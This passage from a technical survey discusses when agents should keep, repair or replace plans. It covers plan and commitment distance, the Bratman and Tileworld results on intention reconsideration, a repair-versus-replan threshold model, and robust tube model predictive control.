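Plan distance ignores the order of actions. If a rover was going to photograph a rock and then drill into it, but now drills first, the distance is zero, even though the photograph will now show a hole in the rock. *Plan proximity* (Patrón and Birch, 2009) proposes a measure that takes order into account. It finds the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, with gaps allowed, and counts the actions left over.

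The longest sequence of actions that the plans "A, B" and "B, A" share in the same order has one action. One action is left over in each plan, so the difference is 2. Dividing by the plans' total of four actions gives 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patrón and Birch combine this figure with the share of facts that differ between the plans' expected end states.

This measure has the opposite weakness. If a robot collects two parcels from the same shelf in reverse order, the difference is again 0.5, even though the order may not matter. Neither measure includes timing, so a plan that does everything an hour late has a distance of zero from the original.

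Plan distance also depends on how the designer describes the actions. Babli and colleagues give the example of a delivery in five steps: load the package, board the truck, drive, get out and unload. The truck becomes unavailable and the driver takes another. Every step names the truck, so the new plan removes five actions and adds five. The distance is 10, the largest possible for two plans of this length. If nobody else needs either truck, the change hardly matters. If the designer had left the truck's name out of the actions, the distance would have been zero.

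The problem is worse for plans made of continuous quantities. If the two-route robot turns by 11.1 degrees instead of 11, that counts as a changed action, just as a turn in the opposite direction would. It makes more sense to measure the distance between the two paths. The same applies to action chunks, the short sequences of movements that some learned robot policies predict at once.

Babli and colleagues propose a *commitment distance* based on the objects that a plan uses. It compares each new action with every action in the old plan:

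1. Each object in the old action scores 1 if the new action uses the same object, and 0.5 if the new action uses only another of the same type.
2. The actions score another 1 if they are of the same kind, such as "load".
3. The total, divided by the number of different objects and kinds of action in the pair, gives their similarity. Subtracting this from 1 gives their distance.
4. The new action keeps its distance from the closest old action, and the commitment distance is the average over the new plan.

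Suppose a new driver loads the same package into the same van in the same city. Three objects match, the driver is of the right type, and the action is of the same kind, for a total of 4.5 points. The old and new actions together involve five different objects and one kind of action, so the distance is $1 - 4.5/6 = 0.25$.

The paper's main example involves two agents. Agent A plans to drive a package from one city to another in a van and announces that the van will be there at time 500. Agent B plans to use that van to take the package on to a village that trucks cannot reach. Then A's driver drops out, and the van turns out to be in a different village near the starting point. A new driver can either take a truck that is already in the city or walk to the van and fetch it.

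| Agent A's new plan | Actions | Plan distance | Commitment distance | Effect on agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the truck | 5 | 10 | 0.57 | Loses 368 time units fetching the van |
| Fetch the van | 9 | 14 | 0.40 | None |

Using the truck gives the smaller plan distance, because fetching the van adds four actions, but using the van gives the smaller commitment distance, because B may have plans for the truck. Babli and colleagues tested their planner in 60 randomised two-agent trials drawn from logistics, rover and robot-navigation problems. They report that it can spare other agents from revising their plans when this is avoidable, and can otherwise reduce the time those agents lose.

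Despite its name, commitment distance doesn't penalize dropping an old action, because it averages only over the actions in the new plan. When the rover Opportunity drops only the relay that Spirit needs, its other nine actions all have exact matches in the old plan, so the commitment distance is zero. Plan distance is only 1, even though Spirit's data never arrives.

| Change | Plan distance | Order-sensitive difference, before division | Commitment distance |
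|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions swap places | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Another truck makes the whole delivery | 10 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Opportunity drops the relay | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of these numbers identifies the dropped relay as the serious change. For that, the planner needs to know what Spirit is relying on.

### Similarity, speed and promises in a warehouse

Talamadupula and colleagues represented promises directly in their warehouse experiment, where forklifts and transport vehicles bring packages from shelves to packing stations. Packages could fall off, and vehicles could break down and need a tow to the garage. The experiment used 48 problems with one to twelve packages each. The planner aimed in turn for speed, for similarity to the old plan and for keeping commitments.

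A commitment here was a fact that the old plan would have brought about, such as a package being on a particular transport. If the new plan never brought about the same fact, it incurred a penalty of one unit. The new plan could meet the commitment through different actions from those in the old plan.

Planning for each aim gave the best results on that aim's measure. Planning without constraints was fastest, and planning for similarity produced the smallest plan distances. But planning for similarity also generally broke the most commitments, even more than planning from scratch, which did not take the old plan into account.

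Talamadupula and colleagues suggest two reasons why a new plan that closely resembles the old one may still break commitments to others. Even the most similar plan has to change some actions, and those may be the ones that created the commitments. And because the world has changed, an action that stays in the plan may no longer have the effect others were counting on.

The experiment, however, counted every fact of the chosen kinds as a commitment, whether or not another agent depended on it. It also gave them all the same weight, so a forklift holding a package counted as much as a package delivered for packing. The results show that keeping a plan's actions is a poor way to preserve such facts, but they don't measure how much harm the broken commitments would have caused.

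### Schedule nervousness

Factories face the same problem when they revise production schedules. A small change in expected sales can move many orders, along with parts deliveries and workers' shifts. Production planners call this *schedule nervousness*.

Suppose a factory expects to sell 60 units in week one, 61 in week two and 60 in week three. Starting a production run costs 100, and storing a unit for a week costs 1. The cheapest schedule is to make 60 units in week one and 121 in week two, which costs 200 for the two runs and 60 for storage. If the forecast for week two falls from 61 to 59, the cheapest schedule is to make 119 units in week one and 60 in week three. The total cost falls from 260 to 259, but the factory needs almost twice as many parts in the first week.

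A common remedy is a *frozen horizon*, a period at the start of the schedule that can't be revised. If the factory freezes week one, it still makes 60 units that week, then 119 in week two. This costs 260, one more than the new optimum, and the suppliers don't have to change their first delivery. But the factory can't respond to a real change within the frozen period. If orders for week one jump to 80, it has to meet the difference from stock or deliver late.

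Plan distance gives a change tomorrow the same weight as a change next month, so it has no equivalent of the frozen period. A planner can correct this by counting changes to early actions more heavily. The right weights depend on how much notice other people need for each action. A supplier may need three weeks to deliver extra parts, while a driver may need only a day to change vehicles.

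## When keeping a worse plan is rational

If a supplier has already ordered parts, a factory has a reason to keep its schedule even if a cheaper one turns up. Three other reasons to keep a plan apply even to an agent that works alone. Looking for a better plan takes time, switching to it can use a lot of resources, and the apparent improvement may be an error in the estimates.

These reasons affect different decisions. The time and computation needed to replan are a reason not to compute a new plan. Losses from switching plans and estimation errors are reasons not to adopt a new plan that the planner has already found. Other people's reliance on the old plan is a reason to keep the new one close to it.

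### Why plans should resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, made the cost of thinking central to his theory of intention. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. Their argument has five steps:

1. Weighing options takes time, and complicated choices take longer.
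2. The world changes in the meantime, sometimes in ways that undermine the assumptions behind the choice.
3. An agent with limited computing power therefore can't weigh every option at every moment.
4. A plan narrows the options. An agent that intends to go to a meeting only has to work out how to get there, and can ignore anything that would make it miss the meeting.
5. A plan can do this only if the agent doesn't keep reopening it, so plans should resist reconsideration.

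In their design, a filter discards options that conflict with the current plan unless they trigger an override. If one does, the agent compares it with the plan before deciding whether to switch. An agent is *cautious* when it reconsiders its plan because of a conflicting option and *bold* when it ignores the option.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot on its way to fix a computer display. Rosie expects a burnt-out picture tube and brings a new one.

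| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Turning it up is far cheaper, so reconsidering pays |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but the thinking costs more than it saves |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | Rosie keeps its plan and has wasted time |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Nothing lost |
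| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Rosie misses a worthwhile gain |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | No | Rosie is right to use the worse tube |

In the last case, if the comparison takes ten minutes and the better tube saves four, Rosie saves six minutes by skipping the comparison.

Rosie can't know in advance which case it is in. Suppose reconsidering takes two minutes, and one time in ten it leads to a change that saves fifteen. The average saving is 1.5 minutes, so reconsidering loses half a minute on average, even though it would occasionally save a net thirteen. A less sensitive override wastes less time but misses more opportunities. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent that reconsidered only when a change was worthwhile would not need to deliberate, because it could adopt the new option immediately.

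It therefore makes sense to judge the habit by its results over many cases, and each decision by whether it follows from a good habit. Bratman later defended a restricted version of this test for people, but conjectured that an unrestricted version might suit the design of artificial planners better.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing such habits. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear.

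In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler version in which the agent fills a hole by walking to it. Their cautious agent reconsidered its plan at every clock tick, their bold agent only after completing its current plan, and a third agent after a fixed number of ticks. They measured each agent's score as a share of the points available and varied how fast the world changed.

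Cariani recounts in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the ranking of the bold and cautious agents depended on how fast the world changed. The bold agent did best in a slowly changing world because it wasted no time on reconsidering, but the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast, since a bold agent can then spend its time walking to a hole that no longer exists.

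Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld. The agent used fuel, could carry several tiles and scored more if a tile's shape matched the hole's, so it had more to think about. Its commitment came from a filter with an override rather than from a timetable. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

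The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, peaked at a moderate rate and then shrank. In a slow world, the agent has few new options to filter out and plenty of time to consider them. Faster change brings more options and leaves less time for each, so filtering helps more. At still higher rates, the agent can complete only a small share of the tasks, and missing a good one does more harm.

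Pollack's results confirm that commitment can help but don't show the reversal that Kinny and Georgeff found. The override may explain the difference, because it let even a strongly committed agent respond to an exceptional opportunity. Thinking may also have taken longer in the richer world, so caution would have used up more time.

The results of both experiments depend on how fast the agent plans relative to how fast its world changes. The two-route robot plans so quickly that it would gain little by skipping a computation, but it still needs a reason to ignore a plan it has just computed.

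### Cheap rules for reopening a decision

The override has to take much less computation than the deliberation it controls, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Pollack and Ringuette had the agent reconsider if a new hole was worth at least a set number of points more than the current target. This rule takes a single subtraction, but it ignores distance. Cariani points out that it can also fail when the goal changes. If the agent has to reach a certain total as soon as possible, a small hole nearby may be more useful than a large one far away. Comparing the overall value of each option would solve this, but it would take almost as much computation as deliberating.

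Later researchers treated deliberation as an action with its own expected value. Cariani describes a rule from Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons that compares two rough estimates. The first is the number of steps to the current target, and the second is the agent's average distance from the squares on the board, divided by the number of new holes since it last deliberated. The agent keeps its plan only if the second is larger. With a target six steps away, an average distance of ten and one new hole, it compares 6 with 10 and keeps its plan. After a second hole appears, it compares 6 with 5 and reconsiders.

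Cariani objects that this rule ignores how much the holes are worth and how close the new ones are, and that it has little to do with expected value. He proposes checking only features that take almost no computation to assess. The agent reconsiders if a conflicting option is good enough on any one of them, such as an unusually high score or a very short distance. His rule takes little computation and applies to many tasks, but a designer still has to choose the features and thresholds.

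An agent can also monitor only its own plan. Boella and Damiano, in *Empirical Evaluation of a Replanning Algorithm*, describe an agent that recalculates the expected value of its remaining steps after every action. It replans if the best value it can still expect has dropped by more than a set amount. This stops it from continuing with a failing plan, but it won't notice a better alternative while its plan is going well.

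### Whether only other agents make a plan worth keeping

Once an agent has decided to replan, the cost of thinking no longer explains why the new plan should resemble the old one. Cushing and Kambhampati (2005), in *Replanning*, argue that the usual reasons for similarity all come down to other agents:

1. A failure means that some part of the plan has to change. Preserving the plan's structure doesn't help to fix the failure and can get in the way.
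2. The original problem already had a measure of a good plan, such as time or cost. Replacing it with similarity needs a justification.
3. The usual justifications are the cost of rescheduling, commitments and acceptance by users. All three involve people or machines that the original problem left out.
4. These others have no claim on a plan until they know about it and rely on some part of it.
5. The new plan should therefore preserve what others rely on. Each commitment can become an extra goal with a reward, and the planner is otherwise free to start afresh.

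In one example, Romeo is driving to a conference in Los Angeles when the conference hotel burns down. A planner that preserves the old plan still sends him to Los Angeles, which is useful only if he has also arranged to meet his friend Bob there.

Preserving the plan can also break the commitment. Suppose the conference goes ahead, but Romeo has forgotten his trainers and can walk no more than 500 metres to each stop on his tour of the city. He has promised to meet Bob at a science museum at noon, and none of his other stops is within 500 metres of it. A planner that keeps as much of the tour as possible may drop the meeting, because getting to the museum requires adding steps to the plan.

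Cushing and Kambhampati call similarity a crude heuristic for keeping commitments, which agrees with the warehouse results of Talamadupula and colleagues. But their alternative requires the agent to know what others rely on. Babli and colleagues point out that the agent must publish its plan in advance and the others must reply with the parts they need. Where communication is limited, similarity may be the best substitute available.

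The third premise is also too broad. Talamadupula and colleagues, including Cushing and Kambhampati, give the example of a rover that has to check a changed plan against its own mechanical and electrical limits. If it can reuse earlier checks for the unchanged parts, a similar plan saves work even if nobody else knows about it. They also count as commitments any set-up costs the agent has already paid. A traveller with a non-refundable train ticket has a reason to take the train even if nobody is waiting at the other end. But the planner doesn't need to value similarity for its own sake in this second case. If the planner's input includes the ticket, it will treat the train as free and favour it anyway.

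### When the improvement is noise

Errors in cost estimates are another reason for a lone agent to be wary of a new plan. When a planner picks the alternative that looks cheapest out of many, it tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose the current plan costs $10, and so does each of ten alternatives. The planner knows the current plan's cost exactly, but its estimate for each alternative has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1. On average, the best-looking alternative will appear to cost about $8.50, although switching to it saves nothing.

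A planner can correct for this by shrinking its estimates. If real savings are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, and errors with standard deviation $e$, then

$$\text{expected real saving} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{apparent saving}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $e = 2$, only a fifth of the apparent saving is likely to be real. If switching costs 1, the new plan is worth adopting only if its apparent saving is more than 5.

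This doesn't refute Cushing and Kambhampati, because the correction doesn't use similarity between plans. It favours the current plan only because the agent knows that plan's cost better, perhaps from having carried out part of it. If both plans are equally uncertain and switching is free, the agent should improve its estimates instead. For example, the two-route robot could average its camera readings, although it would then react more slowly if the block really moved.

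### A threshold for repairing, replanning or giving up

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) combines several of these costs in a mathematical model. Gaurav Tewari of Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect.

A disturbance breaks part of a plan that has $n$ actions left. The *effective depth* of the damage, $d$, is the share of those actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. The agent can repair the plan, replan, or give up for an alternative worth $W$, such as handing the task to a person. The values of these options are

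$$U_{\text{repair}} = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma\,\delta_R(d)\,n,$$
$$U_{\text{replan}} = V - c_P - \sigma\,\delta_P\,n, \qquad U_{\text{abandon}} = W.$$

Here $V$ is the value of the best plan still available. Replanning finds that plan at a cost of $c_P$. Repair costs $c_R(d)$ and produces a plan that is worse by $\Delta(d)$. The terms $\delta_R(d)$ and $\delta_P$ are the plan distances per action, and $\sigma$ is the stability price. The cost of repair rises as the damage gets deeper, while the cost of replanning stays the same. If replanning is worth more than giving up, the agent should repair up to some threshold depth and replan beyond it.

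Tewari's baseline has $n = 30$, $V = 40$, $c_P = 3$, $c_R(d) = 6d^{1.2}$, $\Delta(d) = 8d^{1.5}$, $\delta_R(d) = 0.25d$ and $\delta_P = 0.8$. With these values, replanning changes the plan by 24 units of distance, while repair at half depth changes it by less than four. The table gives the total loss compared with $V$.

| Effective depth | Repair, $\sigma = 0$ | Replan, $\sigma = 0$ | Repair, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Replan, $\sigma = 0.25$ |
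|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.59 | 3.00 | 1.96 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 3.00 | 6.38 | 9.00 |
| 0.8 | 10.31 | 3.00 | 11.81 | 9.00 |

Without a stability penalty, replanning beats repair above a depth of about 0.32. With a penalty of 0.25 per unit of plan distance, that threshold rises to about 0.65. Between these depths, the agent should keep a repaired plan that it would discard if nobody relied on the old one. At half depth, repair is worse by 2.44 before the penalty but stays 20.25 units closer to the old plan, so it is better once the penalty exceeds $2.44/20.25 \approx 0.12$ per unit. Above a penalty of about 0.67, repair beats replanning at every depth.

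When the stability price is high, giving up can also be a better alternative to repair than replanning is. If $W = 30$ and the stability price is 0.4, replanning is worth only 27.4, so the agent should repair up to a depth of about 0.66 and give up beyond that.

The number of actions a break affects depends on how the plan's actions are linked. If all 30 form a single chain, a break at a random action affects 15.5 on average, including the broken one. If they form three separate chains of ten, it affects 5.5. With no stability penalty, the agent should repair the single chain only if the break is among its last nine actions. In the three-chain plan, it should repair unless the break is at the first action of a chain. These counts assume the worst case, in which a break affects every later action in its chain. The damage can be smaller. For example, if another flight arrives at the same time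 as the cancelled one, the rest of the trip is unaffected.

### When to measure the damage

Measuring the depth of the damage also takes effort. Suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, and the stability price is zero. Without measuring, the agent should replan, at a loss of 3. If it measures first, it can repair if the damage is shallow and replan if it is deep, for an average loss of 2.29. Measuring is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 0.71 to the loss.

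If the possible depths are 0.5 and 0.8, measuring the depth has no value because replanning is better at both. An agent that always faces deep damage can safely replan every time, provided that replanning is better than giving up. At a stability price of 0.25, measuring also has no value for depths of 0.2 and 0.5, because repair is better at both.

### Tolerating a plan and counting its patches

In the model so far, the agent must respond to every disturbance. Tewari also considers plans that still work but fit the world less and less well. A mismatch $x$ causes a loss of $\theta(x)$ each period, and the agent can remove the mismatch by taking a fixed loss $\kappa$.

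A version with two periods shows why waiting can be sensible. With probability $p$, a new disturbance in the second period makes the mismatch at least as bad as before, whether or not the agent has revised its plan. Revising now saves $\theta(x)$ in the first period, and saves it again in the second only if no new disturbance comes. If the mismatch costs less per period than a revision, the agent should keep its plan as long as

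$$\theta(x) + (1-p)\,\theta(x) \le \kappa, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta(x) \le \frac{\kappa}{2-p}.$$

If a revision causes a loss of 3 and no new disturbance is coming, the agent should tolerate a mismatch that causes a loss of up to 1.5 per period. If there is an even chance of a disturbance, the agent should tolerate a loss of up to 2 per period. Within this range, called the *inaction band*, the agent keeps a plan it would never choose if starting afresh.

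In Tewari's model, faster change favours keeping a plan longer, whereas in Kinny and Georgeff's Tileworld it favoured reconsidering more often. New holes in Tileworld are opportunities that an agent misses if it rarely reconsiders, while a new disturbance in Tewari's model is as likely to spoil a new plan as an old one. A designer therefore needs to know what kind of change to expect as well as how often it will happen.

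Tewari also assumes that repairs leave a plan harder to work with, so each repair since the last full replan adds to a running penalty, which he calls *patch debt*. As the debt grows, the inaction band narrows in his computed example, and replanning becomes more attractive than another repair. If the debt can grow large enough, every series of repairs eventually ends in a full replan. If the penalty levels off early, patching forever can be the best policy. The model doesn't allow for repairs that tidy up the plan and so reduce the debt.

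The model also implies that if replanning is free and the stability price is zero, the agent should replan after every disturbance, however slight. Tewari presents this result as a formal version of Cushing and Kambhampati's claim. He notes that the agent may still patch slight damage if the patch is free and as good as a new plan. The model assumes that replanning always finds the best plan and that the agent knows what each option is worth, so it leaves out noise.

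Tewari ran about 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model and found no violations of his results. These evaluations check the algebra, not the behavior of real agents. He didn't fit the baseline numbers to data, so 0.32 and 0.65 are illustrations, not recommended settings. His comparison with published experiments, including one on travel itineraries, is only qualitative.

### Hysteresis in entry and exit

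A well-known 1989 model by the economist Avinash Dixit shows the same kind of inertia in a firm that pays a cost to enter a market and can't recover it on leaving. In his main example, production costs 1 per unit, entry costs 4, the interest rate is 2.5% and the price fluctuates unpredictably by about 10% a year.

If the firm expected the current price to last forever, it would enter above 1.10, which covers production and the interest on the entry cost, and leave below 1.00. Because the price may change, it should instead wait to enter until the price reaches about 1.47, and stay until the price falls to about 0.77. Between these prices, the firm should remain as it is, whether in or out of the market. Its best decision therefore depends on its history, which is a form of hysteresis.

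If the firm left and the price recovered, it would have to pay the entry cost again, so it isn't staying merely because it has already spent the money. An agent has a similar reason to keep a plan if abandoning it would mean losing a reservation, position or set-up that would be hard to regain.

In Dixit's model, waiting makes sense partly because the price may recover. The mismatch in Tewari's model never shrinks on its own, so his agent lacks that reason to wait. Dixit's model better fits a robot waiting behind a person who may step aside.

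### Guarantees without a forecast

Dixit and Tewari both assume that the agent knows how likely each change is. Computer scientists who study online decisions look for rules that work without this knowledge.

Suppose the current plan wastes 1 unit of resources per minute compared with an alternative, switching uses 6 units, and the agent doesn't know how long the task will last. The agent can keep the plan for six minutes and then switch. If the task ends before the switch, the agent has done as well as possible. Otherwise it uses 12 units, compared with 6 if it had switched immediately. This rule therefore never uses more than twice as much as the best choice in hindsight.

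The guarantee gets weaker if costs can rise and fall and the agent can switch back and forth. In 1992, Borodin, Linial and Saks proved that the best possible guarantee for a rule without randomness is $2n-1$ times the cost of the best sequence of choices in hindsight, where $n$ is now the number of plans. That is a factor of 3 for two plans and 19 for ten.

Another standard is *regret*, the agent's extra loss compared with sticking to the single best plan throughout. Over $T$ rounds with a fixed penalty for each switch, regret can be kept to about $\sqrt{T}$ if the agent learns after each round what loss every plan would have incurred. One way is to give each plan one random head start and always follow the plan with the best running total, since the head starts make the leading plan change rarely.

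If the agent sees only the loss of the plan it followed, it has to switch plans to learn about the others. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres proved in 2014 that worst-case regret over $T$ rounds in this setting grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$ growth, ignoring constant factors. A planner that can accurately simulate the alternatives avoids this extra regret because it can compare plans without switching to them.

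## Robust model predictive control and plans that absorb disturbances

The shortest way round the block touches its corner, so an error of one centimetre can make the two-route robot's plan fail. If the steering keeps the robot within 10 centimetres of its path and the camera places the block to within 2 centimetres, the planner can treat the block as 12 centimetres wider on each side. This lengthens the right-hand route from 10.19 to 10.24 metres and keeps the plan safe under every bump and camera error within these limits.

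Robust model predictive control (MPC) works out such margins systematically. The designer states how large the disturbances can be, and the controller keeps the system within its limits under any disturbance up to that size. A common version, tube MPC, keeps the real path inside a *tube*, a band around the planned path, for every such disturbance.

### Building a tube

Take a system with a single state $x$, which the controller has to bring to 0:

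$$x^+ = 1.2x + u + w.$$

Here $x^+$ is the next state, $u$ is the input and $w$ is an unknown disturbance between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. With no input or disturbance, $x$ grows by 20% per step. The controller must keep $x$ within 5 of the target and $u$ between $-1$ and $1$.

If the controller applies a fixed sequence of inputs without measuring the state, the deviation from the plan also grows by 20% per step, and each disturbance adds to it. The deviation can reach 0.1 after one step, 0.22 after two and 5.9 after fourteen. Therefore, no fixed sequence of fourteen inputs can guarantee that the state stays within its limit, even if the system starts at the target.

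Tube MPC avoids this by correcting each planned input:

1. Make a *nominal plan*, one that ignores the disturbance. The planner uses the model $z^+ = 1.2z + v$ to find inputs $v$ that bring the nominal state $z$ towards 0.
2. Add local feedback. The controller applies $u = v - 0.7(x - z)$, which pushes the real state back towards the planned one.
3. Find the *invariant error set*, a range that the deviation $e = x - z$ never leaves once inside. Subtracting the nominal model from the real system gives $e^+ = 0.5e + w$. If $e$ is at most 0.2, the next deviation is at most $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2$, so the tube extends 0.2 to either side of the plan.
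4. Tighten the constraints. The planned state must stay within 4.8, so that the real one stays within 5. The correction can use up to $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ of the input, which leaves 0.86 for the plan.
5. Require the plan to end in a safe region. Once $z$ is within 1.2 of the target, the simple rule $v = -0.7z$ respects the tightened limits and halves $z$ at every step.

The table shows a five-step plan that starts at 3 and pushes as hard as the tightened limit allows. At every step, the disturbance moves the state 0.1 away from the target.

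| Step | Planned state | Real state | Deviation | Input applied | Deviation without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | −0.86 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.58 | 0.15 | −0.97 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.23 | 0.18 | −0.98 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.79 | 0.19 | −0.99 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 0.19 | −0.88 | 0.74 |

The plan never changes during this run, and the input never exceeds its limit.

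In a system with several states, the error set is the sum of the effects of all past disturbances, and the feedback shrinks these effects step by step. This infinite sum is hard to compute exactly, so designers add up the first few terms and enlarge the result to cover the rest. In the example, the first three terms give $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175$. After three steps the feedback has shrunk a disturbance to an eighth of its original size, so they enlarge the sum by dividing it by $1 - 1/8$, which gives 0.2.

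### Why the planner never runs out of plans

A controller has *recursive feasibility* if, once it has found a valid plan, a valid plan exists at every later step. For the tube controller, the argument is short:

1. The planner has five inputs, $v_0$ to $v_4$, that respect the tightened limits and end in the safe region.
2. The controller applies $v_0$ plus the correction. The nominal state moves exactly as planned, because the nominal model contains no disturbance.
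3. The inputs $v_1$ to $v_4$ are therefore still valid. Adding one step of the rule $v = -0.7z$ keeps the nominal state in the safe region.
4. These five inputs form a valid plan for the next step. The planner can look for a better one but doesn't need to.

The second step fails for ordinary MPC, which starts each new plan from the measured state. Suppose the state is 4.95 and the controller applies the full input of −1. Without a disturbance, the next state would be 4.94, and the system would slowly return to the target. A disturbance of 0.1 puts it at 5.04. From there, even the full input cannot stop the state from growing, so no valid plan exists.

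The tube controller can run the whole nominal plan using measurements only to compute the correction. The drawback is that the plan doesn't get shorter when a disturbance pushes the system towards the target. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, let the planner choose a new nominal state at each step. It can choose any state whose surrounding tube contains the measured state, so it can always keep the old plan. Once the real state is within 0.2 of the target, the planner can set $z$ to 0, and the feedback alone controls the system from then on.

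### What the caution costs

The tightened input limit slows the system down. With the full input and no disturbance, it would get from 3 to within 1.2 of the target in four steps instead of five.

The controller also can't return from as far away as it could without disturbances. Without them, it could return from any state below 5, where the full input cancels the growth. A nominal plan limited to an input of 0.86 can return only from below 4.3. If the planner may choose the nominal state freely within the tube, the real state can start anywhere below 4.5. No controller could guarantee a return from farther away, because at 4.5 the growth of 0.9 and a disturbance of 0.1 together equal the full input.

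The strength of the feedback determines how much room the tube takes:

| Correction per unit of deviation | Tube, either side | State limit for the plan | Input limit for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.86 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

In this example, the strongest correction cancels each disturbance in one step, but it also reacts more strongly to sensor errors. If the measured state can be wrong by 0.1, the correction can reach 0.38 with the strongest feedback, compared with 0.31 at a strength of 0.7. *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances* (Chisci, Falugi and Zappa, 2002) examines a related trade-off between starting from as many states as possible and settling in as small a region as possible.

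In *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, Raković and Mayne (2005) choose the feedback by optimisation before the system runs. In their example, which has two states and disturbances of up to 0.5 in each, the feedback removes the effect of a disturbance after four steps. Even so, the tube takes up half the distance between the target and the limit on each state, and the correction can require an input of 0.88 when the limit is 2.4. If the disturbances were more than twice as large, this tube would no longer fit around the target within the state limits. The planner needs little extra computation during operation because it solves almost the same problem as in ordinary MPC.

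Nonlinear systems are harder to handle because the same disturbance can cause a larger deviation in one place than in another. One approach replaces the fixed feedback with a second MPC controller that steers the real system towards the nominal path. The designer can then set the margins by simulating many disturbances.

### Min-max MPC

Min-max MPC chooses the plan that minimises the objective function under the worst possible sequence of disturbances. Tube MPC minimises the objective function assuming no disturbances, and uses the worst case only to keep the system within its limits.

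A min-max planner that looks for a fixed sequence of inputs would find no solution in the example with a horizon of fourteen steps, because the deviation grows too large. It could look for a policy instead, but optimising over all policies is usually too hard. As a compromise, it can fix the form of the feedback and optimise the rest. It may still have to compare every combination of extreme disturbances, which with two extremes per step means about a million over twenty steps. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) cites the finding that min-max methods require a lot of computation and often perform poorly.

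### When ordinary MPC fails under tiny disturbances

An MPC controller is *inherently robust* if it keeps the system near its target under small disturbances even though its model ignores them. Controllers for linear systems with linear constraints and quadratic costs have this property. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues showed in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004) that nonlinear MPC can lack it. The systems in their examples are stable without disturbances, but arbitrarily small disturbances make them unstable. In *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), the same researchers had found that the problem can come from state constraints, or from terminal constraints combined with a short horizon.

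Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, points out that MPC often produces discontinuous feedback. An example of his shows how badly this can turn out. The system has two states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an input $u$ between −1 and 1. If $r$ is its distance from the origin, it moves according to

$$x_1^+ = (1-u)\,x_1, \qquad x_2^+ = u\,r.$$

The planner looks two steps ahead and must reach the origin exactly. If $x_1$ is not zero, the only valid plan is $u = 1$ followed by $u = 0$. From (1, 1), this leads to (0, 1.414) and then to the origin.

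Now suppose a disturbance adds 0.001 to both states at every step. After the first input, the system is at (0.001, 1.415). Because $x_1$ is not exactly zero, the planner needs two steps again and starts with $u = 1$. This cancels $x_1$ but transfers the whole distance to $x_2$, and the disturbance then makes $x_1$ positive again. This repeats at every step, so $x_2$ grows without limit, by at least 0.001 each time.

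The failure occurs because the controller replans after every step. Each plan would bring the system to the origin in two steps, but the controller carries out only the first step. If it carried out both before replanning, the system would reach (0.002, 0.001) and stay within 0.004 of the origin from then on.

### Hard constraints and continuous value functions

In Teel's example, the *value function*, the cost of the best plan from each state, has a jump. If the cost of each step is the squared distance from the origin, the best plan has cost 1 from (0, 1) and about 2 from (0.001, 1). The hard terminal constraint causes the jump. It allows any first input when $x_1$ is zero, but only one for every other value of $x_1$. The set of permitted plans therefore changes abruptly, so the maximum theorem does not apply.

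It helps to soften the constraint, for example by letting the plan miss the origin at a penalty of 100 per unit of distance. From (0.001, 1.415), applying $u = 0$ misses by 0.001, for a penalty of 0.1, while the extra step would add about 2 to the objective. The planner therefore chooses $u = 0$, and the system gets close to the origin. *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* applies the same idea to nonrobust examples and compares different penalties and horizons in simulation. Allan and colleagues also soften constraints on the state, because a disturbance can make a hard constraint impossible to satisfy and the controller still has to choose an input.

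Either a continuous control law or a continuous value function is enough for inherent robustness. In their 2025 journal article *Beyond inherent robustness*, Kuntz and Rawlings trace the first condition to proofs from the 1990s and credit the second to Grimm and colleagues.

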